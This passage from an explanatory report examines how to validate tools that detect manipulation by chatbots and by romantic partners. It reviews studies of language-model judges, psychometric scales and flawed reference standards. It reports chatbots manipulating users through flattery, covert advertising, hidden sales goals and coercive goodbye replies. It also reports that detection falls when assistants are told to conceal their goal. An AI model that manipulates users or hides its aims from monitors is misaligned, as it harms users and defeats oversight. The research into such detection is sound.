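The first group followed the manipulative chatbot in 71.7% of choices, but the dark patterns may not have changed all of those choices. All five groups talked to that chatbot, so nobody knows how often people would have followed an honest one. Participants accepted 77% of the suggestions that came with flattery, the highest figure for any of the five patterns, but they might have accepted a sensible suggestion about Paris just as often without the compliment. Measuring the effect of the flattery would take a sixth group, whose chatbot made the same suggestions without it. The 18-point difference shows that the warnings changed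 choices, but not how many choices the manipulation had changed.

### Telling the judge what to look for

The Watchdog monitor had definitions of the five patterns it was looking for, but a tool in ordinary use may encounter a kind of manipulation that nobody described to it. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested how much this matters, using ten categories of "hidden intention", defined as a covert agenda in a chatbot's answers that can steer what people believe or do. The categories include emotional manipulation, covert advertising, insecure computer code, fake consensus ("most people think...") and deliberate vagueness.

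The test set has about 400 answers per category, half with the planted behaviour and half without. Language models judged each answer twice, once given a description of the category in question and once given only a general instruction to look for manipulation.

| Judge | Missed when told | Missed when not told | False alarms when told | False alarms when not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 20% | 10% | 19% |
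| o3 | 22% | 52% | 10% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% | 2% | 15% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 27% | 11% | 10% |

Without a description, o3 missed more than half of the planted cases, while Claude Opus 4 flagged most answers, including two-thirds of those with nothing planted. GPT-5.4, the newest of the four, missed more than GPT-4.1 in both versions of the test. Srivastav and colleagues also gave the judge all ten descriptions at once, which is closer to what a developer could do in practice. GPT-5.4's misses fell back to 18%, but its false alarms doubled to 21%. Half of the answers in this test contained planted behaviour, so a smaller share of flags would be correct where manipulation is rarer.

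The averages combine categories with very different miss rates. GPT-4.1 missed 23% of the deliberately vague answers when told to look for vagueness and 96% when not told. Across the other nine categories, it missed 10% when told what to look for and 12% when not, so vagueness accounts for nearly all of the increase in its misses. o3's misses increased more broadly, from 18% to 47% across those nine categories. The increase was especially large for answers that refused harmless questions, from 1% to 88%.

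Some of those refusals were refusals to discuss pizza. A judge asked whether a chatbot is manipulating someone could reasonably call that silly rather than manipulative. The researchers know that the answer contains the behaviour they planted, but whether that behaviour is manipulation depends on the definition, so some of o3's "misses" may be disagreements about what the word means.

The category closest to Nora's case is emotional manipulation, where the planted answers made people feel guilty about food or work. GPT-4.1, without a description, matched 89% of these labels. Srivastav and colleagues also asked three people to check a sample from each category, and for emotional manipulation the majority view matched 36 of 40 labels, or 90%. GPT-4.1 therefore matched the labels about as often as the human readers did. With a sample of only 40, the human figure could plausibly be anywhere from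 81% to 99%, but a tool can't be expected to score much higher than people do when some of the labels are doubtful.

### Harder innocent cases

In that test, many of the innocent answers were ordinary replies to ordinary questions. Jiang and colleagues set a harder task, in which every reply pushed the customer towards an option. Half used something the customer had disclosed, such as anxiety or lack of money, as a reason or as pressure. The rest used other sales talk, such as arguments about the merits of the options. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.6-Flash averaged about 62%, even though their instructions described what to look for. Both are among the cheaper models in their families, so larger ones might do better.

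Much smaller models that the researchers trained on thousands of labelled replies scored 79%, and 83% when they could also read the customer's message. These smaller models had an advantage because the same two language models had labelled both the training and the test examples. As with a pattern bank, a detector can score higher by learning the labellers' tendencies.

The same reply can be manipulative or harmless depending on the customer's message. Jiang and colleagues kept each reply the same but reversed the meaning of one sentence in the customer's message, for example replacing "Money is extremely tight for me right now" with "Money is not an issue for me right now". In 4,226 cases, this changed the label. A detector that read only the reply could do no better than chance on these cases, while one that read both messages was right 96% of the time. Nora's tool has a similar problem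 if she pastes in only Ben's half of the conversation.

### Testing on clear-cut patients

A medical test that is tried out only on easy cases can look more accurate than it will be in practice, a problem clinical researchers call spectrum bias. Suppose researchers try out a blood test for cancer on 100 patients with advanced tumours and 100 healthy students. It detects 95 of the tumours and clears 98 of the students. A hospital then uses it on people with stomach pain. Of every 100 cancers there, 80 are at an early stage, and the test finds only half of those. It still finds 95% of the other 20, so it detects 59 of the 100. It also clears only 70% of the patients without cancer, because many of them have an inflamed bowel, which raises the same substance in the blood.

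Obvious scripted guilt trips and neutral turns about Paris restaurants are easy to tell apart, like advanced tumours and healthy students. Nora's tool has to distinguish subtle guilt trips from honest messages from lonely partners, which is more like distinguishing early tumours from inflamed bowels. Jiang and colleagues found signs of this difficulty. When customers had disclosed a vulnerability, a trained detector missed 15% to 29% of the manipulative replies from open-source models, depending on the vulnerability. When customers had said the opposite, it missed 8% to 16%. The researchers suggest that a sentence comforting an anxious customer shares most of its words with one exploiting the anxiety.

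Planted cases tend to be overt because researchers need to be sure the manipulation is there. In the first version of Smith and colleagues' AI adviser, the manipulation was so obvious that participants often recognised it without help, and the team had to make it subtler. Srivastav and colleagues deliberately chose overt examples to see whether judges would fail even in favourable conditions. Excluding cases with disputed labels can also make a test easier. Jiang and colleagues tested detectors only on replies where both labelling models agreed, which removed many borderline cases.

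The planted examples are also short. The answers in *Unknown Unknowns* are single replies, and the Watchdog conversations lasted 28 turns. Ben and Nora have lived together for two years. If Ben writes "it's fine" whenever Nora goes out and then sulks for a day, the manipulation may lie in the repetition, and a test made of single replies doesn't measure whether a detector can find a repeated pattern.

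Ethics limits how severe the planted cases can be. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* explains that really harming participants would be indefensible, so the researchers used small losses as a stand-in. In the Watchdog study, participants didn't have to pay for the worse hotel or stay in it. Researchers therefore can't subject people to the seriously harmful manipulation that the EU's AI Act bans.

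Manipulation in commercial products can be harsher than what researchers plant in experiments. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how six companion apps replied to users who were saying goodbye. In five of them, an average of 37% of replies were manipulative, and 13% of the manipulative replies involved "physical or coercive restraint". The sixth app produced no manipulative replies.

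Researchers can plant severe manipulation if the victim is invented. In one of Jiang and colleagues' simulated conversations, an assistant talks a customer out of getting a second opinion before spinal surgery. Researchers can test a detector on that reply without endangering anyone, but they can't learn from an invented customer whether a real one would have gone ahead with the operation.

Subtlety may lower a detector's score, while severity may raise it. A tool that catches most scripted guilt trips may miss Ben's, and it may catch threats more easily than flattery. The tool may therefore do better or worse in use than its score on planted cases suggests. A more informative test would plant mild, moderate and blatant versions of each tactic, mix in honest messages that resemble them, and report the results for each group separately.

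### When the detector learns the script

A detector can also do well by learning the topic and style of the researchers' examples instead of the behaviour. Srivastav and colleagues trained simple classifiers that did this. In one category, all the refusals in the training answers were about pizza. The classifiers did very well on new answers about pizza, but their performance collapsed on refusals about plants, a topic on which they had seen only normal answers. Performance collapsed in most of the ten categories. Where it held up better, the researchers attribute this to distinctive phrases in the planted answers.

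Something similar can happen without any training. The Watchdog script instructed the chatbot to write two or three warm sentences about one option and exactly one plain sentence about the other, which almost exactly matches the monitor's definition of brand bias. A real company promoting its own hotel could write three sentences about each option and leave out its own hotel's bad reviews. The experiment doesn't show whether the monitor would detect that.

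One remedy is to test detectors on material left out of their training. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on three of the four situations that customers disclosed and tested them on the fourth. They measured how often a detector scored a random manipulative reply above a random non-manipulative one; guessing would achieve 50%. The detectors managed 73%, compared with 84% for detectors trained on the same number of replies covering all four situations. Rewording the replies lowered the score less, by only about three points even when the researchers banned giveaway phrases such as "since you" and "you mentioned". The detectors had evidently learned more than stock phrases, but some of what they learned applied only to the kinds of vulnerability they had seen.

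Detecting the hidden goal was harder. On the same measure, detectors scored 95% at telling whether a push came from an assistant with a sales goal when the assistant had not been told to hide it. When it had, the score fell to 61% for models whose replies had been in the training data and 53% for unfamiliar models. Two people who tried 50 of these replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. The researchers had ground truth for every reply, but the replies didn't contain enough evidence for these readers to find the answer. Adding examples of hidden goals to the training raised the 53% to 84%, which suggests that the replies contained traces of the goal, although these traces may be specific to how these particular models hide it.

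None of these studies planted messages between partners, but researchers could. They might ask 100 volunteers to write a text that makes a partner feel guilty about going out, and another 100 to say honestly that they will be lonely. The evaluator would then know every writer's purpose. Suppose 30 people in each group wrote texts like "Have fun, I'll be on my own again", and the two sets of 30 were indistinguishable. Any tool that read only the texts would have to guess on those 60, so its accuracy would average 85% even if it classified the other 140 correctly. Volunteers writing to order would probably exaggerate, which would make the two groups easier to tell apart, so the limit for real couples is likely lower.

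## Construct validity: testing whether the score measures manipulation

Researchers know the purpose behind a message they planted, but they have no record of the purpose behind the real messages couples send each other. Psychologists have long had the same problem, because nobody can look up how anxious or intelligent a person is. They call such an attribute a construct. Construct validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct it is named after.

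### From a concept to predictions

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains the method with an invented example. Scores on a test correlate 0.50 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test's developer thinks it measures proneness to anxiety. But ambitious students might sweat too, so perhaps it measures ambition.

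If the test measures anxiety, high scorers should seem tense to their friends, and patients with anxiety disorders should score higher than other people. If it measures ambition, scores should correlate with career aims. In the example, scores correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and hardly at all with career aims, so anxiety is the better explanation. None of these measures is ground truth for anxiety, but together the results are hard to explain in any other way.

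Cronbach and Meehl called the theory behind such predictions a "nomological network", a set of laws that connect the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. Before testing a detector for guilt-tripping, its developer could write down a small one:

- Scores should rise when the other person has plans of their own, and stay low when the couple are discussing the shopping.
- People who score high should also make others feel guilty in ways that a friend or relative can witness.
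- Scores shouldn't depend on swearing, the length of the messages or the mood of the person who pasted them in.

When a prediction fails, the tool may be wrong, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have tested the prediction badly. Suppose the developer also predicts that guilt-tripping makes people cancel their plans, but the scores are unrelated to cancellations. The tool could still be accurate, because guilt trips may often fail. In the Google DeepMind experiments, people were less likely to move towards Gemini's side in conversations with appeals to guilt. The developer may revise the theory, but Cronbach and Meehl require fresh data to test the revision, because otherwise a developer could explain away every bad result. Until that evidence is available, they would use a test to form ideas that other evidence must confirm, but not to settle a decision such as whether Nora should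 leave Ben.

### A separate argument for each output

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". The same tool might show one user "this text contains guilt-tripping", another "you were manipulated" and a third "no signs of manipulation". Evidence for one of these outputs may give little support to the others.

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, turned this idea into a procedure. The developer sets out every inference between the raw observation and the final decision, then looks for evidence for each. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's framework, lists four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. The table applies them to the three outputs.

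| Inference | "This text contains guilt-tripping" | "You were manipulated" | "No signs of manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from the messages to a verdict | The tool applies its definition of guilt-tripping correctly. | The tool applies a stated definition of manipulation correctly. | The tool would have recognised any tactic in the messages. |
| Generalisation: from these messages to others like them | A second run would give the same verdict. | Another month of messages would give the same verdict. | The month Nora chose is typical. |
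| Extrapolation: from the messages to the relationship | None, because the claim is only about the text. | The messages reveal what Ben meant, or what he did to Nora. | Whatever Ben does in person also shows up in his messages. |
| Implications: from the verdict to a decision | Nora can reread the message with the definition in mind. | Nora can confront Ben or leave him. | Nora can stop worrying. |

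The first output needs the least evidence, and expert labels can supply much of it. The second also needs evidence linking Ben's words to his intentions or to their effect on Nora, and evidence about scoring can't substitute for that. The all-clear needs evidence about everything the tool might have overlooked, even though it may sound like the most modest of the three. A single message can show that guilt-tripping occurred, but ruling it out takes a search of the whole relationship. A developer could defend "we found none of these 11 tactics in the messages you pasted" much more easily than an all-clear.

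The psychologist Samuel Messick named two ways a score can go wrong. A test can leave out part of the construct, or its scores can depend on something outside it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies this distinction to tests of how well people use AI, where candidates who copy an AI's answer can score well without having the skill. A manipulation detector would have the first fault if it ignored sulking, and the second if it reacted to swearing.

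Messick also argued that validity covers the actions people take based on a score, so the consequences of those actions matter. Harm is evidence against using the score in this way if it comes from a fault in the measurement. For example, the tool might flag people who write in their second language because their phrasing is blunt, leading their partners to trust them less. If a correct flag leads to a painful break-up, however, that harm doesn't count against the tool.

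### Covering the whole concept

To check coverage, an evaluator needs a definition of manipulation to compare the tool with. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a scheme by Wallach and colleagues that separates four things people often confuse. For Nora's tool, they would be the everyday idea of manipulation, the developer's exact definition, the instructions for applying it that the language model receives, and the resulting score of 82%. If the developer skips the definition, the evaluator can't tell what the instructions leave out.

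Developers of AI benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI models can do, often have this problem. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found widespread weaknesses in how they define and measure abilities such as reasoning. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes that the lack of construct validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless". That seems too strong when only the evidence is missing, because an unvalidated benchmark may still measure what its name suggests. But its users have no good reason to assume that it does, and neither do users of an unvalidated detector.

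One question in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which applies these ideas to AI agents, is whether an evaluation covers the full construct or only "an easily measurable subset". For manipulation, the easily measured subset is probably the phrases that websites list as warning signs.

Even careful researchers can lose part of a concept while shortening a questionnaire. In *Development and Validation of the Psychological Abuse in Relationships Scale*, McLindon, Brown and colleagues (2025) reduced more than 530 items from 31 existing measures to 31 behaviours, with advice from academics and survivors. They then surveyed 765 Australian women and used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. To keep the scale short, they dropped most behaviours that were only loosely tied to a group, including "Punished me by withholding affection or refusing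 to speak to me".

Dropping the item about sulking may hardly matter for a survey, since most women who experience this behaviour will probably report other abuse too. But a detector that looked only for the remaining 20 behaviours would miss it every time Ben sulked for a day after Nora went out. McLindon and colleagues were right not to leave the choice of items entirely to the statistics. They kept "Told me I imagined things or denied their own behavior", which also fell just short of their cut-off, partly because most of the women who had experienced it said it made them feel controlled.

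### A detector that tracks hostility

A tool's scores should correlate with other measures of manipulation (convergent validity) and correlate less with measures of other things, such as rudeness (discriminant validity). The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking both at once by measuring at least two things with at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table.

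Suppose an evaluator collects 200 conversations. The tool gives each one a score for guilt-tripping and another for hostility, and a panel of readers rates both without seeing the tool's scores. The correlations come out like this:

| | Tool: guilt-tripping | Tool: hostility | Readers: guilt-tripping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool: hostility | 0.80 | | |
| Readers: guilt-tripping | **0.30** | 0.30 | |
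| Readers: hostility | 0.70 | **0.75** | 0.40 |

The bold figures compare two measures of the same thing. The tool's guilt-tripping score correlates 0.30 with the readers' ratings of guilt-tripping, but 0.70 with their ratings of hostility. The developer could still truthfully advertise that the guilt-tripping score correlates with human judgement, because a correlation of 0.30 across 200 conversations is very unlikely to be due to chance. Campbell and Fiske expected two measures of the same thing to agree more closely than measures of different things, even when the different things are measured by the same method. The hostility score's correlation with the readers' hostility ratings exceeds the 0.70 but not the 0.80, while the guilt-tripping score's 0.30 is far below both.

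Hostility accounts for most of the 0.30. Some messages are both hostile and guilt-tripping, so the readers' two ratings correlate 0.40. A score that reflected only hostility would be expected to correlate 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28 with their ratings of guilt-tripping, which leaves almost none of the 0.30 to attribute to detecting guilt-tripping itself. The tool would probably miss Ben's message, which is polite, and flag a couple who swear at each other about the washing-up.

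Cronbach and Meehl squared correlations to put rough limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. If hostility is no part of guilt-tripping, at least 49% of the variation in this tool's scores is irrelevant (0.70²), so at most 51% can reflect guilt-tripping. The correlation with the readers would suggest a minimum of 9% (0.30²). But Cronbach and Meehl warn that such a minimum is tentative because both measures may share the same irrelevant influence, as they clearly do here.

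An evaluator could add rows for other things the tool might be measuring, such as ordinary persuasion, conflict and low mood. Persuasion needs a row because "you'd enjoy it, and your sister will be there" is also an attempt to change someone's mind. Conflict is harder to separate from manipulation. Salcioglu and Cankardas (2026), who developed a psychological abuse scale with 1,012 women in Turkey, point out that telling abuse from couple conflict takes context that many existing scales don't collect. Low mood matters most when the tool reads a user's own account, since a depressed person may describe the same evening more bleakly.

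*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) looked for convergent and discriminant validity in 56 AI benchmarks, including safety benchmarks. It checked whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others that supposedly measure the same thing. The one change needed to apply this method to a detector is to compare scores across conversations instead of models.

*A Systematic Review Evaluating Psychometric Properties of Parent or Caregiver Report Instruments*, a review of questionnaires about child maltreatment, criticizes Campbell and Fiske's table for having no clear pass mark. It prefers confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether answers group together as the developer predicted and handles measurement error better. But factor analysis doesn't show what the grouped questions measure, so twenty questions about hostility would group together very well even if the developer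 had labeled them "manipulation".

### Groups, change and equal meaning

Cronbach and Meehl describe how the makers of a questionnaire on attitudes to the church tested it by comparing the scores of churchgoers with those of people who didn't go. If the two groups had scored the same, that would have cast serious doubt on whether the questionnaire measured those attitudes. A perfect split would also have been suspicious, because some people go to church without much enthusiasm.

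The choice of groups matters just as much for a detector. Messages from people in a refuge for abuse survivors should score higher than messages from happy couples, but the hostility detector would pass that test too. Couples in counselling for frequent arguments make a better comparison group, because they are hostile to each other but usually neither partner controls the other. McLindon and colleagues couldn't make either comparison, since every woman in their sample had reported at least one form of abuse in a screening question.

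Scores should also change when the behaviour changes, and only then. If Ben stops writing "it's fine" every time Nora goes out, his score should fall over the following months. If Nora's mood improves because she starts sleeping properly, the tool's score for last spring's messages should stay the same. If the tool scores accounts she types from memory, an evaluator could ask her to describe the same argument twice, once on a good day and once on a bad day. A large difference between the scores would mean that the tool is partly measuring how she feels.

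A score should mean the same thing for different groups of people. Translating the tool's output isn't enough, because a phrase that sounds like a reproach in one language may be a normal goodbye in another. *Toward a Contextually Valid Assessment of Partner Violence* used focus groups with displaced women in the Middle East to learn what partner violence meant in their lives, rather than starting from Western questionnaires. The scale was developed in English, Arabic and two Kurdish languages at the same time.

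Similar problems can arise between neurotypes, such as autistic and non-autistic people. Some autistic people write very literally and may mean "I'll be on my own tonight" only as a statement of fact. To test for this, an evaluator could ask 100 autistic and 100 non-autistic volunteers to each write an honest message to a partner who is going out. If the tool flagged 30 messages from the first group and 10 from the second, its error rate on honest messages would be three times as high for the autistic writers, and its overall accuracy would not show this difference.

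### How researchers validated scales of control and gaslighting

Psychologists have validated questionnaires for behaviors related to manipulation, and a developer might want to use one as the reference standard. In *Psychometric Properties of the Coercion in Intimate Partner Relationships Scale*, Wilson and Timmons Fritz (2021) tested a long questionnaire on coercive control, which they define as the systematic use of demands, threats and surveillance to control someone. Of their 541 participants, 472 came from an online marketplace for paid tasks and 69 were university students. Participants reported how often their partner had done things such as checking their phone, and how often they had done the same to their partner.

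The answers grouped roughly as the theory predicted, into nine kinds of demand, three kinds of threat and one kind of surveillance. The total for coercion by a partner correlated 0.68 with a similar total from another checklist of controlling behaviour, which also included physical and sexual violence. The coercion total barely correlated (−0.12) with a tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

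The most awkward result is the correlation of 0.71 between coercion and physical violence by a partner. Wilson and Timmons Fritz count it as support because their theory says that violence often accompanies control. That is reasonable, but coercion correlated at least as strongly with violence as with the checklist of control. This was true of the total score and of demands, threats and surveillance separately. The scale may therefore measure how abusive a relationship is in general. Showing that it measures control in particular would require testing it on people whose partners control them without hitting them.

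The spread of the answers adds to this doubt. The median score for threats by a partner was 31, the lowest possible, so at least half of the participants reported that their partner had never made any of the 31 listed threats. In a sample like this, much of the correlation between two checklists can come from the difference between people who report almost nothing on either checklist and people who report a lot on both.

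In *The gaslighting relationship exposure inventory*, Tager-Shafrir, Szepsenwol and colleagues (2024) gave a much shorter questionnaire about gaslighting to 509 Israelis and 395 Americans in relationships. In both countries, the answers to its 11 statements formed a single group. The scores were strongly related to psychological abuse and only weakly to other kinds of partner violence. This is better evidence that the questionnaire measures a distinct concept than there is for the coercion scale.

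The wording raises a different problem, because most of the statements have people report a feeling and blame their partner for it. Dolan (2024), in *Are you a victim of gaslighting?*, printed the full list, and nine of the 11 statements begin "My partner makes me", as in "My partner makes me feel like I'm in the wrong". Someone with depression may feel in the wrong most of the time, whatever the partner does. The researchers found that people with higher gaslighting scores were more depressed, even after allowing for other abuse, and they see this as a sign of the harm gaslighting does. But depressed people may also find the statements easier to agree with, and surveying everyone only once can't separate the two explanations.

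Men reported more gaslighting than women in both countries, a result that surprised the researchers, who warned against drawing strong conclusions from it. Tager-Shafrir and colleagues had found that the scale has "metric" invariance across gender, meaning that each statement is related to the overall score about equally strongly for men and women. But comparing averages also requires that men and women with the same experience give the same answers. If men more readily agree that a partner "often accuses me of all kinds of things", the difference in scores may reflect how men and women answer rather than what they experienced.

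None of these researchers had ground truth. They compared participants' descriptions of their partners in one questionnaire with the same participants' answers to other questionnaires. McLindon and colleagues also asked how scared or controlled each behaviour had made the women feel. This is sensible evidence for a scale of harm, but close agreement with such a scale would show that a detector matches what users already believe about their partners. Dolan notes that the gaslighting inventory is for research only and shouldn't serve as a definitive measure of abuse.

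### Judging the scales by the COSMIN standards

COSMIN is an international project that sets standards for health questionnaires. *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures* (Prinsen, Mokkink and colleagues, 2018) explains how reviewers should apply them. Reviewers rate each property of a questionnaire as sufficient, insufficient or indeterminate. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 23 studies of questionnaires about partner violence in *Evaluation of the measurement properties of intimate partner violence screening instruments*.

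*Assessing the parent–infant relationship*, a review that used the COSMIN standards, reports that they require more than 85% of the items to be relevant and the set to cover all the key concepts. The coercion scale does well on coverage because its theory drew on police reports and on interviews with experts and people who had experienced partner violence.

A questionnaire meets the standard for structure if it passes any one of three indices of how well the predicted groups fit the answers. *Quality of mobility measures among individuals with acquired brain injury* gives the thresholds: CFI (or the similar TLI) above 0.95, RMSEA below 0.06, or SRMR below 0.08. All seven parts of the coercion scale pass, but the part on how victims respond to demands passes only on SRMR. It scores 0.94 on the first index, 0.07 on RMSEA and 0.06 on SRMR.

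COSMIN also requires the items in each part to be consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.70. Most parts of the coercion scale exceed 0.95. But when 42 students answered again two weeks later, their two scores for coercion by a partner correlated at only 0.62, below COSMIN's usual minimum of 0.70. They were more consistent about their own behaviour, for which the two scores correlated at 0.79.

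According to the review of child maltreatment questionnaires, COSMIN gives evidence about structure more weight than correlations with other measures. This is risky, as a scale from Hong Kong shows. Choi (2020), in *Validation of the scale for assessing the psychological vulnerability*, gave 718 young adults a Chinese questionnaire on the experience of being abused by a partner. Its structure easily met the standard, with a CFI of 0.97, but its scores correlated only 0.13 to 0.17 with reported partner violence, and about as much with depression (0.15) and anxiety (0.17). Some correlation with depression is expected, because abuse can cause it. But a measure of abuse should correlate more strongly with abuse than with depression or anxiety, and these figures don't show that it does.

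A detector's developer could adopt most of these standards, though the ones for structure apply only if the tool scores several tactics separately. The standards for coverage and repetition apply to any tool, and Nora could reasonably expect its developer to publish the results.

### Can the predictions succeed when the concept is wrong?

In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden objected to this whole approach. They argued that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, and a network of correlations establishes neither condition.

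A score can match its developer's predictions even if the trait it is meant to measure does not exist. Suppose a developer believes that some people have "toxic energy" and measures it by counting their unanswered calls and one-word replies. She correctly predicts that couples with high scores will argue more, be less satisfied and split up sooner, and that their friends will like the partner less. Toxic energy may still not exist, because unhappy couples ignore calls, argue and split up anyway.

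Cronbach and Meehl had already accepted part of this when they wrote that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'". They would also have found the four predictions too similar, since unhappiness explains all of them. Predictions provide stronger evidence when they come from separate parts of the theory. If toxic energy belongs to a person, it should persist in his next relationship, even a happy one, so normal calls and replies there would be evidence against the developer's theory. Smith's *On construct validity* likewise treats validation as a continuing test of both the theory and the measure. Continued testing makes a mistaken concept harder to keep, although one whose predictions happen to come true could survive for years.

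Experiments come closer to what Borsboom and colleagues require. An evaluator could rewrite a guilt-tripping message as an open request for company, keeping its length, politeness and mention of being alone. In a second version, she could keep the guilt trip but make the tone ruder. If the score falls for the first version and stays the same for the second, and this holds across many messages, the tactic itself is affecting the score. Jiang and colleagues did something similar when they reversed one sentence in a customer's message.

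Intentions are harder to measure than tactics. By Borsboom and colleagues' definition of validity, a tool that reads only Ben's words can measure his intent only to the extent that people who mean to manipulate write differently from people who don't.

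## Estimating accuracy when every standard of comparison is flawed

Evidence of construct validity can show that a score reflects guilt-tripping, but Nora can't learn from it how often the tool is wrong. To find out, evaluators usually treat expert labels as the truth and calculate the tool's sensitivity and specificity against them, so the experts' mistakes distort these estimates.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 messages are manipulative, a prevalence of 20%. The experts catch 70% of these and correctly clear 95% of the other 800, so they flag 140 messages that are manipulative and 40 that are not. A perfect detector flags exactly the 200 manipulative messages. Scored against the experts, it matches 140 of their 180 flags, an apparent sensitivity of 78%. The evaluator counts the 60 manipulative messages that the experts missed as false alarms, so the apparent specificity is 760 out of 820, or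 93%.

Medical researchers have rejected a good test because they compared it with a flawed standard. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* (Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues, 2013) describes a blood test for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. Researchers discarded the test because its specificity was only 73% when compared with culture, which means growing the bacteria from a patient's sample. Lim and colleagues reanalysed data from 320 patients in Thailand without assuming that culture was right. They estimated that culture finds only about 62% of infections and that the blood test's specificity is about 95%. If so, most of the test's apparent false alarms were infected patients whom culture had missed.

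### An example with the answers filled in

The remedies are easier to compare on invented data, where the truth is known. In the table below, the experts are as accurate as before. The detector flags 80% of manipulative messages and 10% of innocent ones. When asked whether a message manipulated them, users say yes for 60% of manipulative messages and 20% of innocent ones. All three make mistakes independently of one another. A real evaluator would see every column except the last.

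| Detector | Expert | User | Messages | Of these, manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | Flag | 68 | 67 |
| Flag | Flag | Clear | 48 | 45 |
| Flag | Clear | Flag | 44 | 29 |
| Flag | Clear | Clear | 80 | 19 |
| Clear | Flag | Flag | 24 | 17 |
| Clear | Flag | Clear | 40 | 11 |
| Clear | Clear | Flag | 144 | 7 |
| Clear | Clear | Clear | 552 | 5 |

The detector flags 116 of the 180 messages that the experts labeled manipulative, so an evaluator who trusts the experts would report a sensitivity of 64% instead of 80%.

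### Correcting for known error rates

If the evaluator knows how often the experts are wrong, she can undo the damage with arithmetic. Say she knows that they flag 5% of innocent messages. She takes the 116 messages that both flagged and subtracts 5% of the detector's 240 flags. She then takes the experts' 180 flags and subtracts 5% of all 1,000 messages:

sensitivity = (116 − 12) / (180 − 50) = 104 / 130 = 80%

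The subtraction removes the innocent messages from both figures, leaving 104 of the 160 manipulative messages that the detector caught and 130 of all 200 manipulative messages. Each is 65% of its total, so dividing 104 by 130 gives the same result as dividing 160 by 200.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the experts' false-alarm rate is 5%. At 3%, the calculated sensitivity would have been 73%, and at 8% it would have been 97%. The method also requires the detector's mistakes to be unrelated to the experts'. If the same innocent messages had misled both, raising the number of messages flagged by both from 116 to 131, the formula would have given a sensitivity of 92%. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation of diagnostic tests when there is no gold standard*, warn that correcting an estimate with wrong values can make it less accurate than leaving it uncorrected.

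It is hard to see how an evaluator could get reliable error rates for experts who label manipulation. The evaluator could count the experts' mistakes on conversations with planted manipulation, but they would probably make fewer mistakes on scripted guilt trips than on a real couple's messages, so a correction based on those error rates would be too small.

### Composite standards

A composite standard combines several flawed measures using a rule that the evaluator fixes in advance and that excludes the detector's output. For example, the evaluator might call a message manipulative if either the expert or the user flags it, or only if both do.

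In the example, neither rule gives the detector's true sensitivity. Under the "either" rule, 368 messages count as manipulative although only 200 are, and the detector's sensitivity appears to be 43%. Under the "both" rule, it appears to be 74%. The "either" rule suits infections when each test is almost never positive in a healthy person, because a positive result from any test can then be trusted. In the example, however, users wrongly flag 160 messages, which far outnumber the manipulative ones that the experts missed.

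Rutjes and colleagues also ask whether the combined tests look for the same condition. An expert may label a tactic while the user reports a feeling, and if either is enough to classify a message as manipulative, the classification has no clear meaning. Some researchers therefore report a test's accuracy under every possible rule for combining the results, which at least shows readers how much the estimate depends on the rule.

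### Panels that see more than the messages

*The LEADING guideline* (Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard that the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer proposed in 1983 for testing a diagnostic interview. He called it LEAD, for "longitudinal, expert, all data". Because experts make fewer mistakes when they have more information, clinicians follow a patient over time and use every available source, such as medical records and relatives, before they settle on a diagnosis.

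A LEAD panel for Nora might read six months of messages between her and Ben, the accounts she wrote before she used the tool, and her sister's description of what she witnessed. It could review the case again three months later. The panel might then learn that Nora had forgotten a promise to spend the evening with Ben, which someone who read only his message could not know.

The panel shouldn't see the tool's result, because experts who know it may give it too much weight and then confirm it. Researchers call this incorporation bias. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 medical studies that used panels. Of the 53 that reported whether they had withheld any test results from the panel, 21 had withheld nothing. As a compromise, the panels in two studies decided once without the new test's result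 and again with it, so that readers could see how many decisions changed.

Panels can be consistent. In one heart failure study that Rutjes and colleagues describe, a panel assessed some patients twice, and its two sets of decisions agreed with a kappa of 0.92. As with individual annotators, this shows that the panel's judgement is stable, but not whether it is correct. A forceful member can also sway the others, which is a reason to collect votes separately before any discussion.

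Panels are also expensive, so a developer may be tempted to send them mostly messages that the tool has flagged. This can leave the tool's sensitivity very uncertain, as a breast cancer study shows. Doctors followed up 55% of the positive results from a new test but only 6% of the negative ones. Among the patients they followed up, the test had a sensitivity of 79%. A standard correction for the patients who were not followed up gave 28%, while other methods gave about 71%. The developer can avoid most of this uncertainty by sending the panel a random sample of unflagged messages, large enough to contain some that the tool missed.

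### Retesting only the disagreements

The panel would have less work if it reviewed only the messages on which the detector and the experts disagree. In the example, that means 188 messages instead of 1,000. But even with a perfect panel, the resulting estimates would be too high, with a sensitivity of 85% instead of 80% and a specificity of 91% instead of 90%. This happens because the panel can clear the detector of apparent mistakes but never sees the 12 manipulative messages that the detector and the experts both missed or the four innocent ones that both flagged.

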